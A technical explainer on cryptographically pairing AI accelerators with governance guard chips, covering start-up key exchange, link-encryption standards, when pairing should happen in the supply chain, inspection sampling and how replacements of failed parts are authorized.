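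The duckling model works if the right party contacts the device first. A thief who intercepted a crate of unpaired accelerators could contact them first and pair them all with guards whose keys the thief had already extracted. The model also lets the owner release the device at any time. If a guard had that power, anyone who took over the guard could release the accelerator. The illustrative protocol therefore keeps the model's two states, unpaired and paired, but requires the authority's signature to pair an accelerator or change its guard.

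### Starting up with a known partner

Both chips lose their link keys when the power goes off, so they have to agree on new ones at every start. The authority does not need to take part.

1. A checks the tag on its pairing record and compares the record's counter with its fuses. It then sends a fresh nonce, a temporary public value and the counter.
2. G compares the counter with its own record. It replies with a nonce, a temporary public value, its certificates and a signature over the whole exchange.
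3. A hashes G's public key, compares the result with its record and checks the signature. It then sends its own signature over the exchange.
4. G compares A's key with its record and checks A's signature. Both chips compute the same shared secret, derive link keys from it and exchange short tags to confirm that the keys match. Only then does A turn on its computing circuits, and its data link accepts only traffic protected by those keys.

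The temporary values let the chips create a shared secret without sending it. In an example with small numbers, both chips know the public numbers 5 and 23. A secretly picks 3, computes 5 to the 3rd power, which is 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. G secretly picks 4, computes 5 to the 4th power, which is 625, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 4. A then raises G's 4 to the 3rd power, which is 64, divides by 23 and gets the remainder 18. G raises A's 10 to the 4th power, which is 10,000, divides by 23 and also gets 18, the shared secret. An eavesdropper who knows the public numbers sees only 10 and 4 being sent. The eavesdropper could easily work out the secret from numbers this small, but an ordinary computer cannot do so with the sizes used in practice.

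The chips erase the numbers they picked as soon as they have the shared secret, so someone who extracts G's identity key a year later can't use it to decrypt traffic recorded today. The signatures are still necessary because the exchange doesn't prove who picked the numbers.

A key derivation function, or KDF, turns the shared secret into link keys. It is a one-way function whose output changes completely if any input changes:

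link key = KDF(shared secret, direction, A's identity, G's identity, both nonces, pairing counter)

| Input | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Shared secret | Eavesdroppers computing the link key |
| Direction (A to G, or G to A) | An attacker sending a chip's own messages back to it as if they came from its partner |
| Both identities | A mix-up in which two chips share a secret but disagree about which chips are using it |
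| Both nonces | An attacker replaying a recording of an earlier start-up |
| Pairing counter | A chip with an outdated pairing record getting a working link |

The nonces are mostly a backup here, because fresh temporary values already make each shared secret different. In shared-secret binding without temporary values, the secret is the same at every start, so the nonces are essential.

The direction input also protects the encryption. AES-GCM, the usual method for fast links, needs a different number for each packet encrypted under the same key. Petrie and Aarne warn that repeating a number even once could let an attacker infer the key. If both directions used one key and counted packets from zero, they would use the same numbers immediately. Even a single direction would repeat numbers if its counter were too short. A link that carried 900 gigabytes per second in 640-byte packets would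 send about 1.4 billion packets per second. At that rate, a 32-bit counter would repeat after about three seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last for more than 400 years.

A system with short counters has to replace its keys often. SPDM has an update command that computes each new secret from the old one with a one-way function. Someone who steals the current secret can't work backward to read earlier traffic, but can compute every later secret until the chips make a new exchange of temporary values. SPDM also defines a heartbeat, which ends a session after two periods without a message. An accelerator could use this to stop running soon after someone unplugs its guard.

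All of this assumes that the circuit that keeps A switched off works. Alternatively, the guard could supply something the accelerator can't work without. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the accelerator's firmware, or its tuned settings, with a key that tampering would destroy. They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who could unlock every device after getting the firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee at the manufacturer. Settings that differed from chip to chip would make such a leak less useful. But if the guard held the only copy of those settings, a broken guard could permanently disable a working accelerator.

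### What the link standards provide

A designer could build most of the start-up protocol from the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Alibaba and other companies contributed to it. It supports China's SM2 signature algorithm, which could matter for a guard that rival governments share. It is also an international standard, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

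SPDM's certificate mode uses almost the same four messages. The chip that starts the exchange sends 32 random bytes and a temporary public value, and its partner replies with its own random bytes and public value, plus a signature. The first chip then sends its signature and a tag that proves it has derived the right key, and the partner acknowledges this. Extra messages carry the first chip's certificates if the partner doesn't already have them. Instead of a certificate, each side can also use a public key that it received earlier in a trusted setting, which closely resembles named-partner binding. SPDM has no field for a pairing counter, but its messages have room for up to 1,024 bytes of the designer's own data, and the signatures cover any such data in the first two messages. The protocol also produces a spare secret for deriving other keys. DMTF leaves that derivation to the designer,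 so a chipmaker could use the formula above.

The pre-shared-key mode implements shared-secret binding. DMTF requires the two chips to have the secret in advance and recommends at least 256 bits. The chip that answers doesn't have to contribute a nonce, because some simple chips can't generate one. Without one, an attacker could replay an old exchange and open a false session. DMTF notes that the false session would not leak secrets as long as the keys remain safe. But if an accelerator switches on its computing circuits whenever a session opens, a false session would start it without its guard. A paired accelerator must therefore always contribute its own nonce.

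Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) list PCIe link encryption and CXL, another connection used in servers, among the standards that build on SPDM. PCIe's encryption shows why it matters who supplies the link keys. A controller opens an SPDM session with a device's port and sends it 256-bit AES-GCM keys, with a separate key for each direction and each of three kinds of traffic. The port at the other end of the link gets matching keys, and the controller then starts the encryption.

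In products for confidential computing, that controller is usually trusted software or firmware on the host processor. In a governed server, the host belongs to the operator. If the host could choose the link keys, it could imitate the guard. The guard would therefore have to act as the controller, and the accelerator would have to reject keys from any other source.

UALink, an open alternative to Nvidia's NVLink, has a security layer called UALinkSec. *Securing UALink in AI clusters with UALinkSec-compliant IP* (Dingee, 2026) describes how it encrypts traffic end to end with AES-GCM, across clusters of up to 1,024 accelerators. The chip design company Synopsys offers a circuit that derives keys and encrypts at the link's full speed of 200 gigatransfers per second per lane, so encryption need not slow the link. UALinkSec protects data from the switches along the way, but it would also hide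 the data from a guard placed there. The encryption would therefore have to end at the guard, with one set of keys between the accelerator and its guard and another between that guard and the rest of the cluster.

UALinkSec protects traffic only when the operator enables it, and Dingee describes authentication as optional in the Synopsys circuit. A paired accelerator would have to require both, because a link that can fall back to unprotected traffic would work without the guard.

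### Swapping chips on a live link

The pairing of a server's processor with its trusted platform module (TPM) is a test case for the illustrative protocol. A TPM is a security chip that stores keys and a record of the software a computer has started. In many servers it is a separate chip on an unprotected connection. Someone with access to the board can therefore alter the messages or move the TPM to another machine, and could attack a guard in the same ways.

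The Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) ties a TPM to its host with a secret unique to that host. During setup, the host's firmware checks the TPM's certificate to rule out a counterfeit, then creates a memory slot in the TPM over an encrypted session. The TPM locks an application's secret and releases it only when the slot contains a particular value. Every restart clears the slot, and the firmware must feed in the host secret to produce the value again. A thief who moves the TPM to another machine can't recreate the value in the slot without the host secret, even if they know what the value should be.

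This protects what is inside the security chip but does not stop the processor from running without the chip, which is the protection guard pairing needs. The guidance also advises deriving two values from the host secret, one for encryption and one for authorization, so that the same value never serves both purposes. That advice is still useful for any binding that relies on a shared secret.

Three years later, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public review, explained why a fixed secret is not enough. An attacker who controls the connection over which the processor loads its firmware can make it run altered firmware, and that firmware could misuse the secret. The draft instead uses DICE keys, which change whenever the firmware changes, to set up an SPDM session between the processor and the TPM.

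The illustrative protocol has the same weakness if G signs with a long-lived identity key that altered firmware can still use. Instead, G should sign with a key tied to its current firmware and send the certificates that link that key to its identity key. A would compare the identity key with its pairing record and separately check that the authority had approved the firmware. The pairing record would then stay valid after a legitimate update.

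The draft also describes an attack that swaps the TPM partway through start-up. The attacker lets the first stage of the processor's firmware identify the real TPM, then redirects the next stage's messages to a fake one and switches back before the operating system loads. To prevent this, each stage passes the TPM's identity key to the next, which checks that it is still talking to the same chip. If a message goes missing or arrives altered, the processor gives up its access to the key until the next restart. An accelerator should similarly erase its link keys and stop work until a new exchange succeeds. It could first let the link resend damaged packets a few times to allow for ordinary transmission errors.

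Another attack in the draft resets the TPM while the processor keeps running, which wipes the TPM's records and lets the attacker write false ones. A guard that counted a training run's operations would be vulnerable to the same attack if a reset could clear its count. If the guard lost its link keys at every reset, the accelerator would detect the reset and stop. The guard would also have to save its count somewhere that a reset couldn't clear.

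The draft differs from the illustrative protocol most in who decides whether the two chips belong together. Trusted Computing Group requires no explicit pairing in this design. Instead, a remote computer examines the evidence from both chips and decides. This suits a cloud company checking its own servers, but someone running diverted accelerators would never contact the remote computer.

### From one pair to a cluster

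Pairing secures the short link between an accelerator and its guard. The guards also need keys for traffic among themselves. In full, Petrie and Aarne's protocol for creating them has seven steps:

1. A network map declares which devices may send data to which others, and gives each device a unique ID.
2. Each guard reads the map and lists the devices to which it needs to send data.
3. The guard gets those devices' public keys. It can ask an outside governance system, which returns the keys and an approval, possibly with limits on time or bandwidth. Or it can look them up in a local table, which would typically come from the accelerator's manufacturer.
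4. The guard generates a random link key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. The guard encrypts this link key with each recipient's public key and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the link key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipients load the link key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

If the guards request approval from an outside system in step 3, that system receives the shape of every cluster before any work begins, and it could restrict a training run to a fixed number of accelerators. It would also reduce the public-key arithmetic, which grows quickly with the number of guards. If all 72 guards in a rack sent data to each other, step 5 would take 5,112 public-key encryptions. For 1,024 guards, it would take more than a million. Some switches speed up training by doing arithmetic on the data passing through them, and these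 would need their own guards and keys.

An implementation would have to fill some gaps. In these steps, the sender does not sign its link key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, so the recipient would need a signature or other proof of origin to be sure that the link key came from an approved guard. The steps also omit the temporary values used in the start-up protocol, so someone who recorded a cluster's traffic and later stole a recipient's private key could recover the old link keys and decrypt everything that other guards had sent to that recipient.

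Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a more basic weakness. Each guard encrypts all its outgoing data with one key and gives that key to every recipient, because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. An attacker who compromises one guard can use the keys that guard has received to read what the other guards send, or to forge messages from them. In a rack where all 72 guards exchange data, one compromised guard would expose the other 71. A separate key for each pair of sender and recipient would limit the damage to the compromised guard's own connections, but the rack would then need 5,112 keys, and a guard sending the same data to 71 recipients would have to encrypt it 71 times.

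Petrie and Aarne suggest making forgery harder by having each guard occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent. Recipients could then detect forged messages, but only after the next signature arrived, and the design would have to allow for lost packets. The signatures would not stop an attacker from reading the traffic. A designer could limit how much an attacker could read by dividing the cluster into smaller groups and having each guard use a different key for each group, but shared data would then have to be encrypted once per group.

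## At what point between the factory and the data center should pairing happen?

An accelerator and a guard can exchange pairing messages wherever they are connected and powered. The location matters because a thief could take the accelerator at any point before pairing, and because whoever holds the two chips during pairing has the best chance to cheat. The main options are to pair them at package test, board assembly or installation, or to let the accelerator accept the first guard connected to it.

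### Who holds the accelerator at each stage

An accelerator starts as one of several dozen rectangles, called dies, on a silicon wafer. At wafer test, a machine touches each die with fine probes to find the defective ones. A packaging plant cuts out the good dies, mounts them next to their memory and tests the finished packages. A contract manufacturer then solders the packages onto boards, a server maker builds the boards into servers or racks, and the operator installs these in a data center.

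| Stage | Who has custody | Is the guard there? | What a thief could do with an accelerator that needs no guard | Who could witness a pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Foundry or test contractor | No | Little, without a plant that can package it with memory | Inspectors at a few plants |
| Packaging and final test | Foundry or packaging contractor | Usually not | Mount it on a compatible board and run it | Inspectors at a few plants |
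| Board assembly | Contract manufacturer | Yes, if it goes on the same board | Bypass the guard and run the board in a compatible server | Inspectors at more plants |
| Server integration | Server maker | Yes | Bypass the guard and run the server anywhere | Inspectors, or the authority over a network |
| Installation | Operator | Yes | The operator could bypass the guard | A visiting inspector, or the authority over a network |

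The riskiest period is between final test and board assembly. A packaged accelerator is small enough to carry in a bag, and it needs only a board, power and cooling to run. This period would be longer if the guard were in a network card, because the card and the accelerators might not be put together until server tray assembly.

### Pairing in the factory

At package test the guard is usually somewhere else, so the test machine would have to write the hash of an absent guard's public key into the accelerator. This protects the accelerator early, since a stolen package would start only with that guard. But the manufacturer must then bring two particular chips together weeks later, perhaps in another country, and if one of them fails, the other has no partner. If 1 percent of accelerators and 1 percent of guards failed before the board was finished, about 1,980 working chips out of 100,000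 pairs would lose their partners and need new ones.

Package test is a better place to install the governance key authority's public key. Every accelerator gets the same key, so nobody has to match chips, and the accelerator can later use the key to check an approval for whichever guard it is connected to.

At board assembly, both chips are on the same board and can run the whole pairing protocol over the link they will later use. The manufacturer can seal the enclosure soon afterward, while inspectors are still there. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that outsiders can check the tables against each other. If the tables also listed the pairs, a secret pairing would be missing from some of them.

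The drawback is that a stolen paired board still works, because the thief gets the guard along with the accelerator. The thief can then use the accelerator for anything the guard's rules allow, such as smaller training runs if the guard blocks only very large ones.

### Installation under a voucher

The authority could instead wait until the accelerator reaches its data center. Engineers have worked out how to do something similar for network equipment, using a voucher, which is a signed statement that tells a new device whose control to accept. Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, describe a voucher system for routers and other devices that arrive unconfigured. The device has an identity certificate from the factory, the buyer runs a server called a registrar, and the manufacturer runs a signing authority. The process works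 as follows:

1. The device finds the registrar and presents its factory certificate. It accepts the registrar's certificate only provisionally.
2. The device sends a voucher request that contains a fresh nonce, signed with its identity key.
3. The registrar checks that it was expecting this device. It finds the signing authority's address in the device's certificate and sends it a request signed with the registrar's own key.
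4. The signing authority decides whether to accept the buyer's claim, perhaps by checking sales records. If it accepts, it logs the claim and signs a voucher containing the device's serial number, the nonce and a certificate for the buyer's network.
5. The registrar examines the voucher and the log of earlier claims on the device. It can reject the voucher but can't change it.
6. The device checks the signature and the nonce, then stores the buyer's certificate as the one to trust.
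7. The device reports the result, and can then get a local certificate from the buyer's network.

For an accelerator, the governance key authority would sign the voucher, which would name a guard instead of a buyer. The approval in the illustrative pairing protocol already serves this purpose. But BRSKI relies on the buyer to reject suspicious devices in step 5, and the buyer of a governed server may be the one trying to cheat, so the authority would have to examine the log instead. An accelerator would also have to keep its pairing record after a factory reset, whereas a BRSKI device looks for an owner again.

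The protection a voucher gives depends on what the signing authority checks before issuing it. Pritikin and colleagues allow the authority either to give vouchers to anyone who asks and log the claims, or to issue them only after confirming who bought the device. With logging alone, a smuggler could activate a diverted accelerator, but the log would record its serial number and the network that claimed it.

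Some operators would refuse to connect new accelerators to an outside service. Pritikin and colleagues see three problems with having devices contact their manufacturer directly: the devices need a live connection, they reveal the buyer's network, and the manufacturer becomes responsible for deciding who may use them. In BRSKI, the registrar contacts the manufacturer instead. It can fetch vouchers before the devices arrive if it has their serial numbers, for instance from barcodes on the boxes.

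A voucher fetched in advance can't contain the device's nonce, so it either never expires or relies on an expiry date, which a new device without a trustworthy clock may ignore. The pairing counter would solve this problem for accelerators, because an approval for counter 1 is useless once the accelerator has used it. The authority could therefore sign the approvals for a whole shipment in advance and deliver them on a disk.

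### Vouchers that pass from seller to buyer

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026) is an industry standard that needs no central signature at installation. Each seller signs the device over to the next owner while it stays in its box. Suppose a chipmaker sells a device to a distributor, which sells it to a server maker, which sells it to a data center:

1. At the factory, the chipmaker stores a hash of its own public key in the device.
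2. The chipmaker signs the distributor's public key, the distributor signs the server maker's, and the server maker signs the data center's. These signed keys form an ownership voucher.
3. At installation, the data center sends the device the voucher and signs a fresh challenge with its private key.
4. The device hashes the chipmaker's key and compares the result with its stored hash. It then checks each signature in order, and finally the data center's answer to the challenge.

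The device takes no instructions from the person who installs it, and the whole process can run on a closed network. Someone who steals the box can't use the device, because no seller has signed the thief's key.

A dishonest seller, however, can sign the device over to a smuggler, and the device will accept the transfer. This matters because the accused in the Supermicro smuggling case include a co-founder of the server maker, who was already inside the legitimate supply chain. The voucher also identifies owners only by their public keys, and the FIDO Alliance notes that sellers can change keys over time to hide where devices go. A governed accelerator would have to reject any voucher that the governance key authority had not signed, and the authority would need to know which company controlled the buyer's key.

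### Accepting the first guard

In the duckling model, also called trust on first use, the accelerator would bind to the first certified guard it connected to. Pritikin and colleagues compare a device that accepts an attacker to a duckling that attaches itself to a hungry wolf.

A thief could pair a crate of accelerators with imitations of one guard, because no accelerator can detect that the others have accepted the same guard. An authority that kept a register of pairings would refuse the second request to pair that guard.

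Trust on first use is more reasonable inside a well-watched factory. The sample factory procedure in FIDO Device Onboard relies on it, assuming that the device gets its first credentials in a safe place. It also recommends write-once memory where possible, so nobody can replace those credentials later. A board assembly plant could do the same if inspectors counted the accelerators and guards going in and out.

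The table compares the four choices for an accelerator that stays off until it is paired.

| | Package test | Board assembly | Installation with a voucher | First guard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs to start a stolen accelerator | The guard named in its record | An approval, or the whole paired board | An approval | Any certified guard, or the keys from one |
| Who can witness the pairing | Inspectors at a few plants | Inspectors at more plants | The authority, with or without a site visit | Possibly nobody |
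| Main difficulty | Bringing two particular chips together later | Overseeing every assembly plant | Testing boards and servers before the accelerators may run | Stopping one guard's keys from starting many accelerators |

### Checking the parts on arrival

Someone could still swap parts between the board factory and the data center. A platform certificate can reveal a swap. It is a signed list of a machine's components, tied to the identity of a security chip inside the machine.

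*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype checking system built for the US standards agency NIST, using laptops and servers from makers including Dell, HP and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The manufacturer or another trusted source records details such as serial numbers, components and firmware, and binds them to the machine's hardware identity. When the machine arrives, the buyer's software checks where the record came from and compares it with the parts present. The buyer can repeat the comparison while the machine is in use. The guide is voluntary, and some of its tools were proof-of-concept software, not yet products.

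For a governed server, the list should include hashes of the accelerators' and guards' public keys. An inspector could ask each chip to sign a challenge, then compare the list with the authority's register of pairings. This would reveal whether someone had replaced the real accelerators with decoys during shipping. Serial numbers alone would be weaker evidence, because a decoy can report a copied number.

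Diamond and colleagues also let customers create their own lists as a baseline for later checks. On a governed server, that would allow an operator to remove a guard and sign a list that omits it, so inspectors should accept only lists signed by the manufacturer or the authority. Even a correct list can't stop an accelerator from running without its guard.

### Watching production

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third FlexHEG report, proposes close oversight of the plants that make and assemble guarded devices. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc of countries could keep a representative on site. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guard, and parts would travel between plants in tamper-evident packaging.

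They would also send the guards from each production line to randomly chosen test sites, so that an attacker who had corrupted a line couldn't steer bad guards to a complicit tester. If the attacker controlled one of five test sites, the chance that ten bad guards would all go there would be 1 in 5^10, or about 1 in 10 million. Customers would also receive a random mix of finished devices, which would make it hard for an attacker to buy back a bad batch.

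Finally, inspectors would take about 1 in every 1,000 finished devices for extensive testing. They would feed these devices unexpected inputs, check that tampering triggers the self-disabling mechanism, and image the chips in detail to compare them with the approved design. This testing would destroy many of the sampled devices.

If each device has a probability p of being sampled, it has a probability 1 − p of escaping. All n bad devices escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the inspectors sample at least one with probability:

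1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p = 0.001 of devices are bad and n = 1,000 are sampled, the probability of sampling at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. Aarne and Petrie give the same formula and result, but in a footnote they mistakenly describe the formula as the probability of sampling no bad devices. That probability is (1 − p)^n, or about 37 percent.

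Inspectors can sample a bad device and still miss the flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors might do the most expensive tests, such as thorough imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. The last column of the table assumes that only imaging would reveal the flaw and that inspectors image one sampled device in ten.

| Bad devices | Chance of catching at least one if every sampled device gets the decisive test | Chance if only one sampled device in ten gets it |
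|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

Sampling therefore works best against someone who needs thousands of bad devices to train a large model in secret. It offers little protection against the theft of an existing model, for which Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device may be enough. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 bad devices, inspectors would have to give the decisive test to about 3 percent of all devices, or 30,000 per million, compared with 1,000 per million at the proposed rate.

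Sampling finished accelerators also can't detect the theft of unfinished ones. Inspectors would have to count the good dies at wafer test and account for each one. If 100,000 dies pass and inspectors can find 96,500 paired accelerators, 2,000 scrapped ones and 1,200 in storage, then 300 are missing. A plant could hide thefts by reporting working chips as defective, so inspectors would also have to check the scrap.

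Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version of their measures would probably make production a harder target than other parts of the system. This is plausible for the guards, which most of the measures focus on, but less convincing for the accelerators, unless inspectors count them from wafer test onward or stolen ones don't work.

### Shipping accelerators switched off

An accelerator could be inert from the moment the foundry makes it if its circuits kept it off whenever its pairing counter was zero. Nobody would have to remember to lock it, and a thief couldn't benefit by stealing it before someone did.

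Factories, however, have to run accelerators to find defects, so each chip would need a test mode unlocked by a password unique to that chip. In this mode, the chip could check itself with built-in test patterns while its fast data links stayed off, so a chip stolen at this stage would be of little use for training. After final test, the factory would blow a fuse to disable the test mode permanently. OpenTitan's unlock tokens work in a similar way, but a dishonest contractor at wafer test could copy the tokens.

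Withholding essential firmware would be a weaker lock because of the leak risk described earlier. Petrie and Aarne also describe firmware that needs occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. This might work on existing accelerators but would be vulnerable to attacks on Secure Boot.

Board and server makers also need to run accelerators at full power, because faulty soldering or cooling may show up only under load. If the accelerators stayed off until installation, many of these faults would first appear in the customer's data center. Pairing at board assembly would avoid this. The guard could allow a fixed amount of computing for factory tests, then block further work until the operator presented a voucher at installation. Anyone who stole the board in transit could use only the computing left in the test allowance.

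This combination would close most of the gap that Petrie and colleagues identified in the interim report. A stolen accelerator would need an approval to pair with a guard, and a stolen board could do no more than finish its tests without a voucher. Someone could still break the lock, obtain a false approval or copy the test passwords. The chipmaker could also secretly make extra accelerators without a working lock, and inspectors would have trouble finding them because the design is a trade secret.

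The extra circuits and pairing messages should cost the manufacturer little per chip. Delays could cost more, because the manufacturer can't sell accelerators that are waiting for approval. Suppose the authority takes a week to approve 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each. If the manufacturer pays 8 percent a year to finance that stock, the delay costs about $4.6 million, or $46 per accelerator, which is about 0.15 percent of the price. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a total cost increase of 1 to 2 percent is tolerable in typical cases, and 5 percent if regulations require it. It would be a much bigger problem if the authority stopped signing altogether, because the manufacturer couldn't sell any working accelerators.

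The lock also takes time to introduce, because it has to be part of the accelerator's design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs might take 1 to 4 years, and that the older accelerators would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. During that time, a smuggler could steal older accelerators that lack the lock.

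## What happens when an accelerator or its guard has to be replaced?

When a technician replaces a failed accelerator or guard, the surviving chip still has a pairing record for its old partner, and someone has to authorize a new pairing. Authorization has to be easy enough that operators don't lose a working accelerator whenever a cheap guard breaks, but strict enough that a smuggler can't get an accelerator paired with another guard just by claiming the old one broke.

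### How often parts need replacing

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. TrendForce cites an estimate, based on 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures in that run, that about 9 percent of the GPUs would fail per year. The replacement rate would be that high only if every one of those failures had required a new GPU.

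Failures are frequent in large GPU clusters, but many need no new parts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 100,000-GPU job at Meta fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. For the ten failures that came with an Nvidia error code, the prescribed remedy was to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. In another ByteDance cluster, hardware faults made up only 41 percent of maintenance tickets, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026).

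Published counts of actual replacements are rare. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, report them for Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days. For the H100s, the arithmetic for a cluster of 100,000 is:

2 ÷ 608 × 365 ÷ 146 = 0.82 percent per year

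100,000 × 0.0082 ÷ 365 = 2.2 replacements per day

The true replacement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent, because the estimate is based on only two replacements. Delta's H100s were also busy only 41 percent of the time, and a frontier developer would use them more heavily.

| Basis for the estimate | Accelerators replaced per year | Re-pairings per day for 100,000 accelerators |
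|---|---|---|
| Delta's A100s | 0.36% | 1.0 |
| Delta's H100s | 0.82% | 2.2 |
| Top of the plausible range for Delta's H100s | 3% | 8.2 |
| Llama 3, if every GPU or memory failure had meant a replacement | 9% | 25 |

Older hardware also supports a low failure rate. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites a study of the Titan supercomputer in which more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the best-cooled position survived three years. However, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent per month at IBM, with many failures requiring vendor repair, so an authority should not plan on Delta's rate alone.

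Nobody has failure data for guards, because nobody has deployed them. A very loose substitute is the failure rate of the link between a server's network card and its switch. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 percent of these links fail each month at Alibaba, or about 0.68 percent per year. If guards failed at that rate, 100,000 of them would add 1.9 re-pairings per day, bringing the total to about four when combined with Delta's H100 rate.

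An authority could easily sign four approvals a day, but slow approvals would leave hardware idle. If each approval took a week, about 29 repairs would be waiting at any time. If each repair idled an eight-accelerator server, about 230 accelerators would be idle, or 0.23 percent of the cluster. Operators already keep spares for such delays. Lablup's cluster had 3 spare servers out of 63, and Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job would need 5 percent extra capacity to be available 99.9 percent of the time. A training job can switch to a spare server, whose accelerators already have working guards, while the authority considers the repair.

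A defect shared by many devices would be harder to handle. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that caused a growing number of Meta's solid-state drives to fail. A similar bug in guards could produce thousands of requests in a day, and the authority would need a way to approve them in batches without approving false ones.

### Replacing a dead accelerator

Suppose accelerator A1 has died and its guard, G, still works. The illustrative pairing protocol could handle the replacement as follows:

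1. The authority sends G a nonce. G signs it together with its pairing record, which names A1, and reports that A1 no longer answers.
2. A technician removes A1 and installs A2, a new accelerator whose pairing counter reads 0. A2 and G check each other's certificates and sign a request that names A1 as the part to retire.
3. The authority marks A1 as retired in its register. It then signs a single-use token that names A2 and G and gives the next counter value for each.
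4. G checks the token, replaces A1's hash with A2's and raises its own counter. A2 checks the token, stores G's hash and blows its first fuse.
5. Both chips send the authority signed receipts, and the operator returns A1.

G needs its own counter because an operator might otherwise restore an old copy of G's memory and use G with A1 again. If A1 secretly still works, it will accept only G, and G now rejects A1.

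### Replacing a dead guard

This case carries more risk, because the authority is giving a working accelerator a new partner and the old guard can't confirm anything. Suppose guard G1 has died and accelerator A still works:

1. With its computing circuits off, A signs the authority's nonce together with its pairing record, which names G1 and counter 1.
2. A technician connects G1 to a test bench and challenges it. If G1 answers, the fault is somewhere else and the process stops.
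3. The authority revokes G1's certificate. It then signs a token that names A, the new guard G2 and counter 2.
4. G2 checks the token and stores a provisional record. A checks that the token's counter is exactly one higher than its fuses show, replaces G1's hash with G2's and blows a fuse.
5. A sends a receipt, G2 makes its record final, and the operator returns G1.

The token is useless after step 4, because A's counter now reads 2.

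Information may also be lost when a guard fails. If G1 was counting the operations in a training run, an operator could destroy it to reset the count. G2 should therefore start from the last total that G1 signed, plus the most operations that A could have performed since then. Signing totals frequently would keep any overcount small for an honest operator.

### Moving both chips to a new board

If only the board has failed, the two chips can keep their pairing:

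1. A technician moves both chips to a new board and copies the flash memory that holds A's pairing record.
2. The chips run their normal start-up check. If it succeeds, their matching records and counters prove the old state, and they need no token.
3. Both chips sign a notice of the move, and the authority retires the old board in its register.

If the flash memory failed along with the board, the accelerator no longer has a record of its guard, but the guard can still prove the old pairing from its own record. The authority then signs a token for the same two chips with the next counter value, and the accelerator writes a new record and blows a fuse.

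This works only if a technician can detach the chips without opening a sealed enclosure. If both chips are soldered to a board inside the enclosure, opening it would wipe G's keys and might permanently disable A. A fault that would otherwise cost a few dollars to repair could then destroy the whole unit.

### Parts falsely reported dead

The authority can't tell a dead chip from an unplugged one, so the rules have to make a false report of failure useless. An accelerator reported dead has no guard, and the authority will not sign a token for a retired part. A guard reported dead could still sign statements about a decoy, so anyone relying on a guard's statements must check whether the authority has revoked its certificate.

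These rules fail if the operator has extracted a guard's keys. The operator could then falsely report that guard's accelerator dead, receive a replacement, and report the replacement dead too. Each accelerator reported dead would still accept the same guard, so the operator could run them all with imitations of it. The authority could limit the damage by allowing each guard only one or two replacement accelerators, but it would also need to get the old parts back.

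NVIDIA already requires customers with DGX GB200 systems to get an authorization number before returning a part and to use only replacements that NVIDIA supplies. But a dead chip can't sign a challenge to prove which chip it is, so an operator could return a different broken chip with a copied serial number. A laboratory could read the fuses of a random sample of returned chips to catch this.

The authority could also look for operators that report too many failures. If the annual failure rate were known to be 0.82 percent, an operator of 100,000 accelerators would report about 820 failures a year, give or take 29, and another 100 false reports would stand out. But the plausible range from Delta's data is about 100 to 3,000 failures a year, so 100 false reports could easily go unnoticed. The authority would need several years of reports, broken down by model and age, before this check was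 very useful.

### Updating the list of parts

After a repair, the server's platform certificate, a signed list of its components, is also out of date. The Trusted Computing Group's format handles this with a delta platform certificate, which refers to the earlier certificate and lists only the components added, removed or modified.

If a technician replaces G1 with G2, the delta certificate marks G1 as removed and G2 as added. An inspector starts with the original list, applies each delta in order and compares the result with the parts in the server. For a governed server, each entry should also include the chip's public-key hash and the new pairing counter, so the inspector can check the entry against the accelerator's signed report.

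The operator must not sign the delta, just as it must not sign the original list. The authority should sign the delta only after receiving the receipts for the new pairing. An operator could still hide the latest delta and present an older list, but the accelerator's counter would be higher than the value in that list.

### How many re-pairings to allow

The simplest policy is to allow no replacements. The accelerator would store its guard's hash in permanent fuses, so nobody could change it, even with a stolen signing key. At the substitute failure rate of 0.68 percent, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 680 working ones per year because their guards failed. At $30,000 each, that is about $20 million per year, or 3.4 percent of the accelerators' purchase price over five years. That loss alone exceeds the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable in typical cases.

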